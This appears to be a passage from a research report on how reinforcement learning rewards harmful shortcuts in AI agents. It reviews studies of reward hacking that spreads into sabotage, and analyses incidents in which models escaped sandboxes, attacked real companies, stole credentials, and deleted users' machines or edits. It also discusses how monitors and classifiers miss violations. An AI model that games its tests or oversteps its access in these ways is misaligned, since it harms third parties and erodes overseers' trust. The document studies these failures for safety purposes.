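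Çağatan and Zhao also tried scoring individual steps instead of whole attempts, which should help if the problem is that harmful steps get credit when the attempt succeeds. The outcome was the same, because a method that compares sampled actions can't reward a strategy missing from the sample. Prompts that encouraged exploration increased it at first, but the models then settled on the same shortcut.

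The untrained models showed no gap between visible and hidden scores, and the paper takes this to mean that reinforcement learning created the gap. But those models scored near the minimum on every grid. A model that never reaches the goal can't take a shortcut to it, so the absence of a gap is weak evidence of whether it would take the shortcut if it could.

### From cheating on tests to sabotage

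MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reported a much wider form of carry-over in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They trained models on coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which an agent could cheat the tests, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. The models learned about the cheats in advance, either from the prompt or from synthetic documents mixed into earlier training. After learning to cheat, the models also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and cooperated with malicious actors. Jose and Stastny (2026) summarise these results and reproduce the basic effect in *Shallow Beliefs*.

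In one experiment, researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so the model could pass only by cheating. The rate of cheating reached almost 100%, and a combined score for misaligned behaviour rose as cheating appeared. Part of that score comes from a scenario in which the model can frame a colleague for misconduct. The score did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in runs on a repaired version of the environment.

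The misalignment stopped rising once every attempt in a group cheated. Jose and Stastny saw this most clearly in models that had first read the synthetic documents, and attribute it to the advantages falling to nearly zero. The carry-over therefore depended on the updates made while cheating was spreading.

Inoculation prompting, which MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested, can reduce the effect of learned cheating on other behaviour, even though the reward still favours cheating. During training, the prompt tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but in the experiments of Jose and Stastny its misalignment score stayed close to that of models that never learned to cheat. The reward was the same with and without the prompt, so the reward gap alone can't explain the difference. The difference seems to depend on whether the cheating broke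 an instruction, as the persona selection model would predict. Shen didn't test whether learning to exceed a stated limit, as in the API task, affects other behaviour more than learning the same thing with permission.

Synthetic documents that presented cheating as acceptable did not have the same protective effect. Jose and Stastny trained the model on about 56,000 of them before reinforcement learning. The model then described cheating favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it scored as more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents. They suggest that pretraining had linked cheating with bad character too strongly for this amount of text to undo. Asking a model what it thinks of a harm is therefore a poor way to predict what rewarding the harm will do.

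The size of the effect varies widely between models. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. Most learned to cheat, but wider misalignment was inconsistent. One 7-billion-parameter model framed the colleague in 65% of runs, while the largest model showed almost no increase when it learned the cheats from the prompt. Inoculation prompting gave no clear benefit, and models trained with such prompts had the highest rates in two of the scenarios. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their environments had so few cheats that a model could memorise them without changing more generally.

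*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the technique in its training, including that of Claude Opus 4.6. The paper also cites a finding that the technique protects only partially against cheating itself.

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model, the size of Anthropic's Opus line, on 80 production environments they knew to be exploitable. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Where a scenario had no clear grader, or no harmful way to score well, the trained model seemed well behaved, and the team found no sabotage of research. The model's misbehavior was narrower than what MacDiarmid and colleagues reported, and much closer to recklessness. The habit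 of exploiting environments carried over to far more serious acts, but mostly where those acts would also have earned reward.

### How often real tasks pay for harm

These experiments show the direction of the effect and give some idea of its speed in environments that people designed or selected to reward harm. In the environment built by Jose and Stastny, honest work could never pass. Golechha and colleagues kept problems that a strong model solved only about 5% of the time. When the honest route is seldom rewarded, the reward gap between it and the harmful shortcut is large, and training on the honest route stops sooner.

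Whether a model comes across a harmful shortcut during training probably matters more than its size. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning failed to elicit cheating in models of 8 and 14 billion parameters. But *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* presents a coding environment in which a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family can overwrite the tests and learns to cheat. Shen thinks stronger models may start out safer but could also learn subtler violations, and lacked the computing power to test this.

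An audit of ordinary environments gives some idea of how often they reward the wrong thing. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, asked three leading models to earn full marks without doing the work on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks of command-line agents. The models succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark. They were told to look for exploits, so the figures measure how many tasks have a loophole, and an agent trained normally would probably find fewer.

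Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined code changes that had passed their tests. One public dataset, used to fine-tune a coding agent, kept only attempts whose changes passed. Language models reviewed 873 of those that differed from the reference solution and judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The rate was 5.4% in a second dataset and 2.3% in a third. One wrong fix removed security checks from a login service, and another recognised the test's random seeds and returned stored answers. No person checked the judgements, and a second model reviewing the first dataset marked more of the fixes as wrong.

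Even a low rate of bad examples in fine-tuning data could matter. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez, 2026) uses a mathematical puzzle in which the model can tamper with the program that checks its answers. When 1% of the fine-tuning examples contained cheating, the model learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning amplified the cheating and spread it to other kinds of task. The wrong fixes in Rajan's data are not all deliberate cheats, so the two percentages don't measure the same thing.

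The share of exploitable tasks also depends on which model looks for the exploits. With the same instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 found wrong fixes that passed the tests on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them on 57.8%. Rajan therefore treats the rate as a property of the tests and the attacker together. A later agent may find a shortcut in an environment where today's agent finds none, even if the grader stays the same.

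Both audits count ways of passing without doing the task properly, but not tasks like the busy port, where the agent does the work and damages something else along the way. Shen expects real training data to contain conflicts between reward and permission, and suspects that large training sets can't avoid them entirely, but no audit has yet measured how common they are.

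## Tracing reckless acts of recent agents to a cause

Audits like these look for problems in training environments before an agent trains on them. When a finished agent has done damage, the developer has to work backwards from the act to the training, often without having tracked the behaviour during training. The fullest published attempt to do this is the September 2026 assessment of the four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises.

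### What the four models did

All four models were working on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find information hidden on a target machine. The prompts did not specify which systems the exercise covered.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system after its own target shut down on a timer, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abandon the task, but the exit command didn't work, and the model then broke into a third party's machine.

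Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour, because the models kept writing that the internet around them was simulated. By September, Anthropic no longer took those statements at face value. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result from the model's incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real.

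Anthropic also edited the transcripts and let the models continue from the edited point. A message limiting Mythos 5 to the named systems stopped it in 90% of runs when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns had followed it. Opus 4.7 kept engaging with the real company in 69% of runs. That rate hardly changed when researchers added evidence that the company was real, but it fell to 23% when they added a banner stating that access was forbidden, and to zero when the operator said so. When researchers told the internal model that it could end, without penalty, a task made impossible by a fault, it gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target.

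A model trained on outcomes usually earns the same for giving up as for failing, so any route with some chance of success scores better. The break-ins mostly came after the legitimate route had closed or had failed for a long time, which is when a rewarded shortcut should appear. This is weak evidence, though, because a stubborn habit inherited from earlier training would appear at the same points. Whatever the cause, a model has little reason to look for another route while the legitimate one is working.

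### Searching the training record

Anthropic first searched for the break-ins themselves. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including reinforcement learning episodes, for signs of internet access, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe. It could have missed others, since an earlier and much narrower search had missed the Opus 4.6 incident. But if the wider search was reliable, no break-ins like these took place in training, so training can't have rewarded them. Training could still have rewarded milder versions in simulated environments.

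To find those, Anthropic used language models to flag mild biased reasoning in training episodes. An episode counted if the model being trained recognised a constraint, reasoned its way to a convenient conclusion and then violated the constraint. The table gives the share of episodes flagged at three stages of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.9% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
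| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.1% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 3.4% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 2.4% | 2.5% |

The rate falls in the two middle models and stays roughly flat in the others. A flat rate is more consistent with a harm that reward ignores than with a shortcut that reward reinforces, which is why Anthropic thinks its environments do not directly encourage biased reasoning. Anthropic found no single root cause.

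A separate test of more severe cases gave similar results. Anthropic ran each model five times through twelve simulated scenarios and scored the bias in its reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. Opus 5's average score fell from about 4.4 early in reinforcement learning to 1.7 late in training. Mythos 5.1 stayed below 2 throughout.

But the two measures don't correlate well. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 both finished training with about 2.5% of episodes flagged, yet Opus 4.6 scored far worse in the scenarios. Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild form seen in training relates to what Mythos 5 did in its incident.

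The most common reason Mythos 5 gave for violations in its flagged episodes, at 42%, was that the tests would not check for them. In one example, the model decides that force-quitting and relaunching a program is technically against the rules, but that the grade depends only on the final state of a file. The grader ignores this violation, but if force-quitting also gets the model past an obstacle, it is a shortcut that the episode's reward would reinforce.

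### What a flat rate can hide

A steady rate doesn't prove that reward ignores a harm.

An average over all environments can hide an increase in a few of them. Suppose 1% of episodes come from tasks where biased reasoning leads to reward, and the rate of biased reasoning in those tasks rises from 2.5% to 40%. If the rate falls from 2.5% to 2.1% in all other tasks, the overall rate stays at about 2.5%, even though the first group of tasks has taught the model to justify breaking rules. The model may then do the same outside training.

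Anthropic's measure can also mislead because it is the share of all episodes that were flagged, while the prediction is about the rate per opportunity. A model might meet a serious obstacle in 20% of episodes early on, but in only 10% once it has become more capable. If 2.5% of all episodes are flagged at both points, the rate per obstacle has doubled from 12.5% to 25%.

The classifier flags episodes where the model mentions a constraint and then argues around it. If a model learned to ignore the constraint without mentioning it, the classifier would miss the violation.

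The last problem is that Anthropic took its first measurement early in reinforcement learning, not before it. A habit that had already spread by then would look as if it predated reinforcement learning. The habit could also have come from an older model. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of Mythos Preview, that model learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned from still earlier ones. If reinforcement taught a predecessor to push past obstacles, the successor could start with the habit and show it at a flat rate throughout its own reinforcement learning.

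The flat rows are still not evidence for reinforcement. Mythos 5 behaved worst of these models in the later tests, yet its flagged rate fell during training, which is hard to explain if the environments broadly rewarded such reasoning. Any reinforcement probably came from a small group of tasks.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Anthropic did find one suspicious group of episodes. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it on the ground that the environment was simulated. These episodes clustered in a subset of computer-use tasks, where the model operates websites and applications through a screen. A flaw in some of these tasks made the intended solution unavailable, and the model then tried other things, such as inventing data, guessing large numbers of passwords, resetting other accounts, and bypassing logins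 and warnings. In another episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

The environment in these episodes really was simulated. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may come to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, training could have led to the incidents without rewarding the harm itself.

Whether these tasks reinforced recklessness depends on the rewards the reckless attempts received, which Anthropic doesn't report. If a task is impossible, every attempt scores zero and the update changes nothing. But if resetting someone's account sometimes satisfies the grader, training strongly reinforces the reset, because no honest attempt succeeds. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds this way, its advantage is 7/8 and each of the others has an advantage of −1/8. A flawed task can therefore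 be harmless to train on or among the worst in the set, and a developer can't tell which from the transcripts alone. Comparing the rewards of reckless and careful attempts at the same task would be a first step.

In the families of tasks concerned, the rate of such acts in Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. This is some indirect evidence that the acts were not usually rewarded, since otherwise the rate should have risen. But the fall might instead come from the model learning to finish more of the tasks properly, or from repairs to the environments, many of which Anthropic has since fixed or removed.

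The rates in this group don't predict later behaviour either. Late in training, Opus 5 had a rate of 0.21%, higher than Mythos 5's, but it behaved much better in the tests that followed. These flawed tasks could plausibly have contributed to what Mythos 5 did, but they are unlikely to be the main cause.

### Comparing model versions

A single incident is weak evidence of how often a model would repeat the behavior, so Anthropic built two kinds of simulated test and ran eight models through them. One is a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside its stated scope. The other is a set of coding and data tasks that a model can complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs.

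| Model | Severely harmful act in the exercise | Attempted sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates come from tests in which an automated auditor actively tried to provoke harm. In ordinary monitored use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic recorded unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. The tests were also simulations, and the models committed severe harm only when they had concluded that something about the exercise was fake. It is hard to know how they would have acted if they had believed it was real.

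Mythos 5 did far worse than the others in the exercise, although Anthropic had rated its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8 in pre-release tests. In the sandbox tasks, it was close to Opus 4.6 and better than Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox but still did severe harm in a third of the exercises. If training had made some models more reckless in general, the models that did worse in one column should also tend to do worse in the other, but the table doesn't show that pattern.

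Anthropic has not confirmed what caused the differences in sandbox escapes, but it suspects that reward hacking is the main cause, and it credits the improvement in newer models partly to removing exploitable environments. This is plausible because MacDiarmid and colleagues found that cheating carried over to sabotage in models trained on production coding environments. The evidence specific to the models that differ in sandbox escapes comes from a third test.

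That test imitates an incident disclosed in July 2026, in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. The simulated task has no honest solution, and under the prompt's rules, exploiting an unrelated vulnerability does not count. None of the eight production models attacked the simulated site. A variant of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on environments that encourage reward hacking did so in 38% of runs (error bar roughly 26% to 52%).

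The contrast is good evidence that reinforcing reward hacks can produce attacks on outsiders. The other models' training differed in many ways, but the ordinary Opus 4.8 is a close comparison, and it never attacked. The result is much weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents. Mythos 5 scored zero here and 82% in the other exercise, so whatever made it reckless did not make it behave like the variant. One difference between the two tests is that the prompt here forbids the shortcut, so a model that assumes anything not forbidden is allowed would pass this test and fail the other.

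### The environments left out of Mythos 5

Mythos 5 may differ from its successors because of what its training lacked. Anthropic had built a few environments to teach caution. In one type, researchers make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and reward the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these caution environments and one without them. The second version's rewards also penalised needless clarifying questions. There was weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy, and employees found the second version much more usable. It scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was no larger than those between earlier training runs. Anthropic released the second version. It now considers removing the environments a mistake and thinks the removal likely contributed to the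 model's unusual misalignment.

The two changes work differently. Without the caution environments, training had fewer situations where stopping earned more reward than continuing. Any recklessness the model already had would persist, as harms do when reward ignores them.

The penalty on questions could create a reward gap between going ahead and asking first. Suppose an agent is unsure whose machine it has reached, and finishes its task 80% of the time whether or not it asks. If finishing earns a reward of 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.1, the average reward is 0.8 for going ahead and 0.7 for asking first. Training then favours going ahead, even though the grader never checks whose machine it was. A penalty only on truly needless questions would not have this effect, but when the task has turned out fine, a grader may well judge in hindsight that the question was needless.

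To test the first mechanism, Anthropic took a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from midway through reinforcement learning and compared two continuations of it, the released Mythos 5 and a version trained on a broader set of alignment environments. Their scores on the 1-to-10 scale for biased reasoning were as follows.

| Checkpoint | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Midway, before the fork | 5.2 | 6 |
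| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
| Fork with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The bias declined in both continuations, so on this measure the second half of reinforcement learning did not make the released model worse. The extra environments lowered the mean by a further 1.3 points. This is the best evidence in the assessment because the two models had the same training up to the fork.

It still doesn't establish the origin. The starting point of 5.2 is a checkpoint from the middle of reinforcement learning, so without the same test on a checkpoint from before that stage, it is unknown whether the first half raised or lowered the score. As with blackmail, the success of a remedy doesn't identify the cause. The comparison concerned the environments, so the effect of the penalty on questions remains unmeasured.

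The best-supported finding for the four incidents is that training did too little to teach caution, and for Mythos 5 the fork is direct evidence of this. It is reasonable to suspect that reward hacking also carried over into the incidents, but there is no direct evidence of this from the models involved. Training probably did not reward break-ins directly. We can infer little from this about the early Opus 4.6, which trained on a very different mix of environments and tried to give up eight times. Its behaviour looks most like that of a model with no permitted way to stop. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four incidents with access to transcripts and staff.

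### Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes several reckless acts by early versions of the model. A researcher asked one version to end a single evaluation that had stopped producing useful results, and it shut down all similar evaluations, including every other user's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Another posted internal code on a public page. Several searched a computer's memory for login credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, and in some cases found them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions.

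The card also gives rates for wider groups of acts. The last column below lists the reward gap that each act probably has, which is an assessment and not Anthropic's label.

| Act | Where observed | Rate | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting round network limits to download data that shortcuts the task | Training | Tried in about 0.05% of episodes, succeeded in about 0.01% | Rewarded shortcut, fairly sure |
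| Gaining extra access within the environment when blocked | Training | About 0.2% of episodes | Rewarded shortcut, probable |
| Trying to get round restrictions to reach the user's goal | Internal use | Under 0.01% of completions | Carry-over from rewarded shortcuts, plausible |
| Putting confidential material on pages that outsiders could open | Internal use | Under 0.0002% of completions | Ignored harm, plausible |
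| Destructive action in a simulated production system | Evaluation | 0.3% of tests | Unclear |

An episode can contain many completions (single outputs of the model), so the training rates and the internal-use rates aren't comparable.

The first row is the clearest published case of a production model being rewarded for a shortcut, because the downloaded data let the model skip the work. It was also rare. If the successes were spread evenly over training, only about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts would contain one. They would instead cluster in the tasks that had something to download, where the update would be stronger, but Anthropic does not report whether their rate changed over training.

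In internal use, the model tried to get round restrictions most often when it lacked the access that a task needed, or when a bug or an outage blocked it. Rewarding shortcuts in training would produce this pattern, and the training episodes contain similar acts, some of them successful. When the model was asked to stop one evaluation, it stopped all of them. A grader that checked only whether the named evaluation had ended would pass either action, so this fits a harm that reward ignores. But if one broad command was easier to write than a careful one, reward may have reinforced it as a shortcut. Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether training contained such a task.

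Anthropic's risk update considers several sources of misbehaviour. Training can reward the act itself, or reward a milder fault that spreads. The act can also survive from pretraining, as Anthropic believes blackmail did, or grow out of training examples that each look harmless, which Anthropic calls accidental misgeneralisation. Anthropic attributes the Mythos Preview incidents mainly to accidental misgeneralisation, but says direct reinforcement may have played a part because some similar acts had led to successful reward hacks. It also blames a lack of training on such situations and possibly errors in how it built its environments. In response, Anthropic added environments that provoke and penalise acts such as destructive clean-up and destructive workarounds, and gave no reward in them for finishing the task.

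Misgeneralisation from harmless examples is what this report calls carry-over from rewarded persistence. It is a convenient diagnosis because, by Anthropic's own account, it leaves no direct evidence in the training data. Anthropic's monitoring did find loosely similar reward hacking during training, but it wasn't clear at the time how that would generalise. The argument for misgeneralisation therefore rests largely on the lack of enough evidence for other causes.

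The change in rates between models is easier to establish. When Anthropic restarted real coding sessions from just before a destructive act, Mythos Preview was less likely than Opus 4.6 to act destructively, and both did so in fewer than half of the restarts. The final Mythos Preview was also the least destructive of the models in the simulated production test. Anthropic still considered it riskier overall than earlier models, because it was more capable and people gave it more freedom. A developer who looks only at the number or severity of incidents could therefore conclude that training had reinforced recklessness, even though the model's rate of destructive acts per opportunity had fallen.

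### GPT-5.6 Sol

The deletions reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) look most like the port case. A user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on shared hardware). When the agent couldn't find those names where it looked, it chose three other machines without asking, killed active processes on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that someone's unsaved work might be gone. In another case, a job couldn't read its files, so the agent found cached login credentials and copied them to another machine to get it running.

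OpenAI measured such acts by replaying its internal coding sessions up to a certain point and letting either GPT-5.6 Sol or its predecessor GPT-5.5 take the next turn. A monitor rated the result from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. GPT-5.6 Sol reached level 3 more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed an increase of similar size, though OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low. It never observed level 4, which requires a broader misaligned plan, so these acts were reckless in the narrow sense.

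A separate evaluation places a user's own changes in the agent's way and checks whether they survive. GPT-5.5 preserved them in 88% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 83%. Although GPT-5.6 Sol overwrote more often, both models completed the task correctly without overwriting anything in 44% of cases. OpenAI had previously relied on additional cautionary prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them while also improving its autonomy. If GPT-5.5's score includes the benefit of those prompts, part of the difference comes from the instructions rather than training.

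OpenAI suspects that the rise in severe acts comes partly from the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning effort, and has seen stronger effects when the system prompt stresses persistence. It also describes a tendency to assume that an action is allowed unless clearly prohibited, much like Opus 4.7's assumption about the company it attacked. Training that rewards completed tasks could well reinforce both habits. An agent that stops to ask about a missing machine finishes fewer tasks than one that continues, at least when the grader doesn't check which machines were removed.

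Outside evidence is consistent with this explanation, though it concerns shortcuts that did not damage anyone's property. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, METR could not settle on a single estimate of how long a task the model can complete by itself. The estimate was 11.3 hours if shortcuts such as using hidden test cases counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A model that takes shortcuts this often has probably earned reward for them at some point, which makes it more likely that the habit carries over to work on other people's machines.

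On this evidence, killing the processes on the wrong machines fits a rewarded shortcut better than an ignored harm, because the processes were keeping the agent from finishing the deletion. Choosing the wrong machines is harder to classify. An accurate grader would give no credit for it, but one that counted deletions or trusted the agent's report would. Confidence in either label should be low, because OpenAI does not say what reward the destructive acts earned or how their frequency changed during training. It does report how often the model reasoned about its graders early and late in training, and that rate rose slightly overall.

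eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that users have since made similar complaints about the released model. One user acknowledged that he had let it run directly on his computer with full access. Such complaints can't show whether the rate of such incidents has risen, because they don't include a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

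## Changing the training, and what the response shows

A developer who still controls the training can change one part of it, train again, and see whether the harm becomes rarer. Such a change may reduce the harm without showing what caused it. For example, a large penalty makes a harm rarer whether reward was reinforcing it as a shortcut or ignoring it, so the developer learns little about which was happening.

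### How large a penalty must be

A developer can repair a rewarded shortcut in three ways. In the port example, the developer can put the port number in a single file, so that moving the server works just as well as killing the process. The grader can also fail any attempt after which the old process is no longer running, much as counting new records catches the duplicate payment in AppWorld. Removing the task also ends the reinforcement, but then the agent never practises moving a server.

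The third repair is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward whenever the agent kills the process. Killing then earns 0.9 − λ on average and moving still earns 0.6, so moving wins only if λ is above 0.3. In general, the penalty must exceed the reward gap. If a detector catches the harm only a fraction q of the time, the average deduction is qλ, and the condition becomes

qλ > reward gap

With q = 0.25, the penalty must exceed 1.2. That is more than the whole reward for passing, so withholding the reward from caught attempts isn't enough. If the developer does only that, killing earns 0.9 × (1 − q), which is below 0.6 only if the detector catches more than a third of cases.

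False alarms limit how large the penalty can be. Suppose the detector catches half of the attempts that kill the process but also wrongly flags a tenth of those that move the server. Moving beats killing if λ is above 0.3/(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.75. It beats giving up, which earns nothing and never triggers the detector, if λ is below 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the detector wrongly flags 30% of the attempts that move the server, λ must be between 1.5 and 2. At 35%, no penalty makes moving the best choice, and the agent does best either to kill the process or to give up.

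Training several copies of the model with different penalties can also measure the reward gap. With a KL penalty of strength β, the reward gap changes the log-odds of the harm by gap/β, and the varied penalty reduces the gap by qλ. The table assumes β = 0.1 and an agent that initially takes the harmful route one time in ten and a clean route otherwise.

| Average deduction, qλ | Final rate if the gap is 0.3 | Final rate if reward ignores the harm |
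|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 10% |
| 0.15 | 33% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 10% | 0.6% |
| 0.6 | 0.6% | 0.03% |

A large penalty makes both kinds of harm rare, so a small one is better for telling them apart. The penalty that keeps the harm at its starting rate equals the gap between the two routes' pass rates. This assumes that both pass rates stay fixed. If the agent gets better at moving the server during training, the measured gap will be smaller than the initial one.

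### Penalties where there is no gap

An ignored harm earns the agent no extra reward, so in principle any penalty that the detector applies reliably is enough to discourage it. In practice, the penalty must also outweigh the reward the agent loses by taking care, such as the 0.044 of discounted reward it lost earlier by checking the folder before clearing it.

A penalty, like a reward, acts only on what the agent does, so rare harms are hard to train away. If an agent clears someone else's files in 0.1% of attempts, a detector that catches half of the cases will find one in only about four of every thousand groups of eight attempts. Under the plain gradient, with a penalty of 1 and a choice between one harmful route and one clean one, halving a rate of 10% takes about 6 units of time, while halving a rate of 0.1% takes about 500.

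When the behaviour is common, even a small penalty can work quickly. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained from the same model with identical settings, except that one also received a penalty one-fortieth the size of the reward for success. After 100 training steps, the penalised agent repeated earlier observations and revisited places far less often than the other, and found its target object more often. An agent that goes round in circles does so many times per episode, so the penalty applied often.

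When a harm is rare, the developer can train the model in more situations where the harm could occur, or show the model the right conduct directly. Every demonstration teaches the model something, even if it never misbehaves in training. This may be why training on advice about ethical dilemmas reduced Claude's blackmail so much.

Li and Shi combined penalties with demonstrations. Their program checks each action against written rules, such as not repeating a request that has just been refused, and penalises the offending action instead of the whole attempt. On simulated administration and customer-service tasks, agents trained on outcomes alone broke the rules in nearly every episode. The full method, which also rewards the compliant action and includes a few scripted examples of it, brought violations close to zero while success stayed high. With real shell commands, violations fell from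 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The penalised agent took about 13 productive actions per episode, compared with 4 for the unpenalised agent, so the drop in violations did not come from doing less.

A penalty can do this because it still distinguishes between attempts when a whole group passes or fails and the outcome reward has no effect. But in a group that fails, the penalty is the only signal, and the easiest way to avoid it is to do nothing. When Li and Shi trained on the penalty without any outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run.

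They also report that a developer can safely phase the penalty out once the agent complies. We would expect this for rules that reward ignores, since nothing pushes the agent back towards breaking them. Withdrawing a penalty is therefore a useful test of whether reward ignores a harm or reinforces it, because a rewarded shortcut should return as training continues, provided the agent still tries it occasionally.

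### Codex and the user's edits

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex coding models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. OpenAI added a simulated user to reinforcement learning who made conflicting edits during the task, and rewarded the agent for not reverting them. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the same training, along with extra prompting that tells the agent to ask the user about conflicts.

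The original reward could have produced the habit of overwriting users' edits in more than one way. If a user's edit broke the tests, undoing it would make them pass again, and training would reinforce that. But OpenAI had to add a simulated user, which suggests that the ordinary environments had no user edits to overwrite. I think the habit more likely carried over from tasks where the agent worked alone. There, it could safely assume that any unexpected change was its own mistake, and undoing its mistakes helped it pass. The habit could also predate reinforcement learning. Rewarding the agent for leaving edits alone would help in all of these cases, so we can't tell from the improvement which explanation is right.

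Later scores suggest that the models learned something narrow. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives results on two tests. The first measures whether a model avoids destroying the user's changes during ordinary work. The second measures whether it can undo its own changes after a long session while leaving the user's work in place, which resembles cleaning up the shared folder.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work in clean-up | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
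|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex did better than its predecessor on the first test and worse on the second. Training it not to revert conflicting edits evidently didn't teach it to distinguish its own work from the user's. OpenAI then trained its agents on clean-up as well, with simulated user work to protect, and GPT-5.5 did much better. The table isn't a clean before-and-after comparison, because these models differ in many other ways and GPT-5.2-Codex came after the first model trained with the simulated user.

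### Bad examples and good ones

A more controlled experiment compares showing a model what not to do with showing it what to do. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office assistant in which every tool is labeled as computing, reading, writing, or doing something irreversible, such as sending an email. A program replays the agent's calls and flags any irreversible one that the user had not confirmed. A model with 4 billion parameters made 94 such calls in 498 tasks before fine-tuning, and none after fine-tuning on correct examples.

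They then continued the fine-tuning. They trained a control copy only on more correct examples. For three other copies, they added pairs of next steps from the same point in a conversation, one right and one wrong, and trained against the wrong one. Two of these copies used methods that directly lower the probability of the wrong step (unlikelihood training and NPO), and the third used DPO. Two other recipes started again from the untrained model and changed the correct examples instead. The table gives success on harder office tasks and in an online shop whose tools were new to all the models, and the number of unconfirmed payments, cancellations and refunds in 547 shop tasks.

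| Training | Office success | Shop success | Unconfirmed irreversible calls in shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 74.4% | 7 |
| Correct examples only (control) | 81.3% | 83.7% | 24 |
| With unlikelihood on wrong steps | 77.8% | 62.9% | 16 |
| With NPO on wrong steps | 77.4% | 71.3% | 16 |
| With DPO on pairs | 78.7% | 67.1% | 5 |
| Correct examples, some of declining when the tool is missing | 83.7% | 77.9% | 42 |
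| Correct examples, some of declining when the tools don't fit | 83.0% | 73.9% | 64 |

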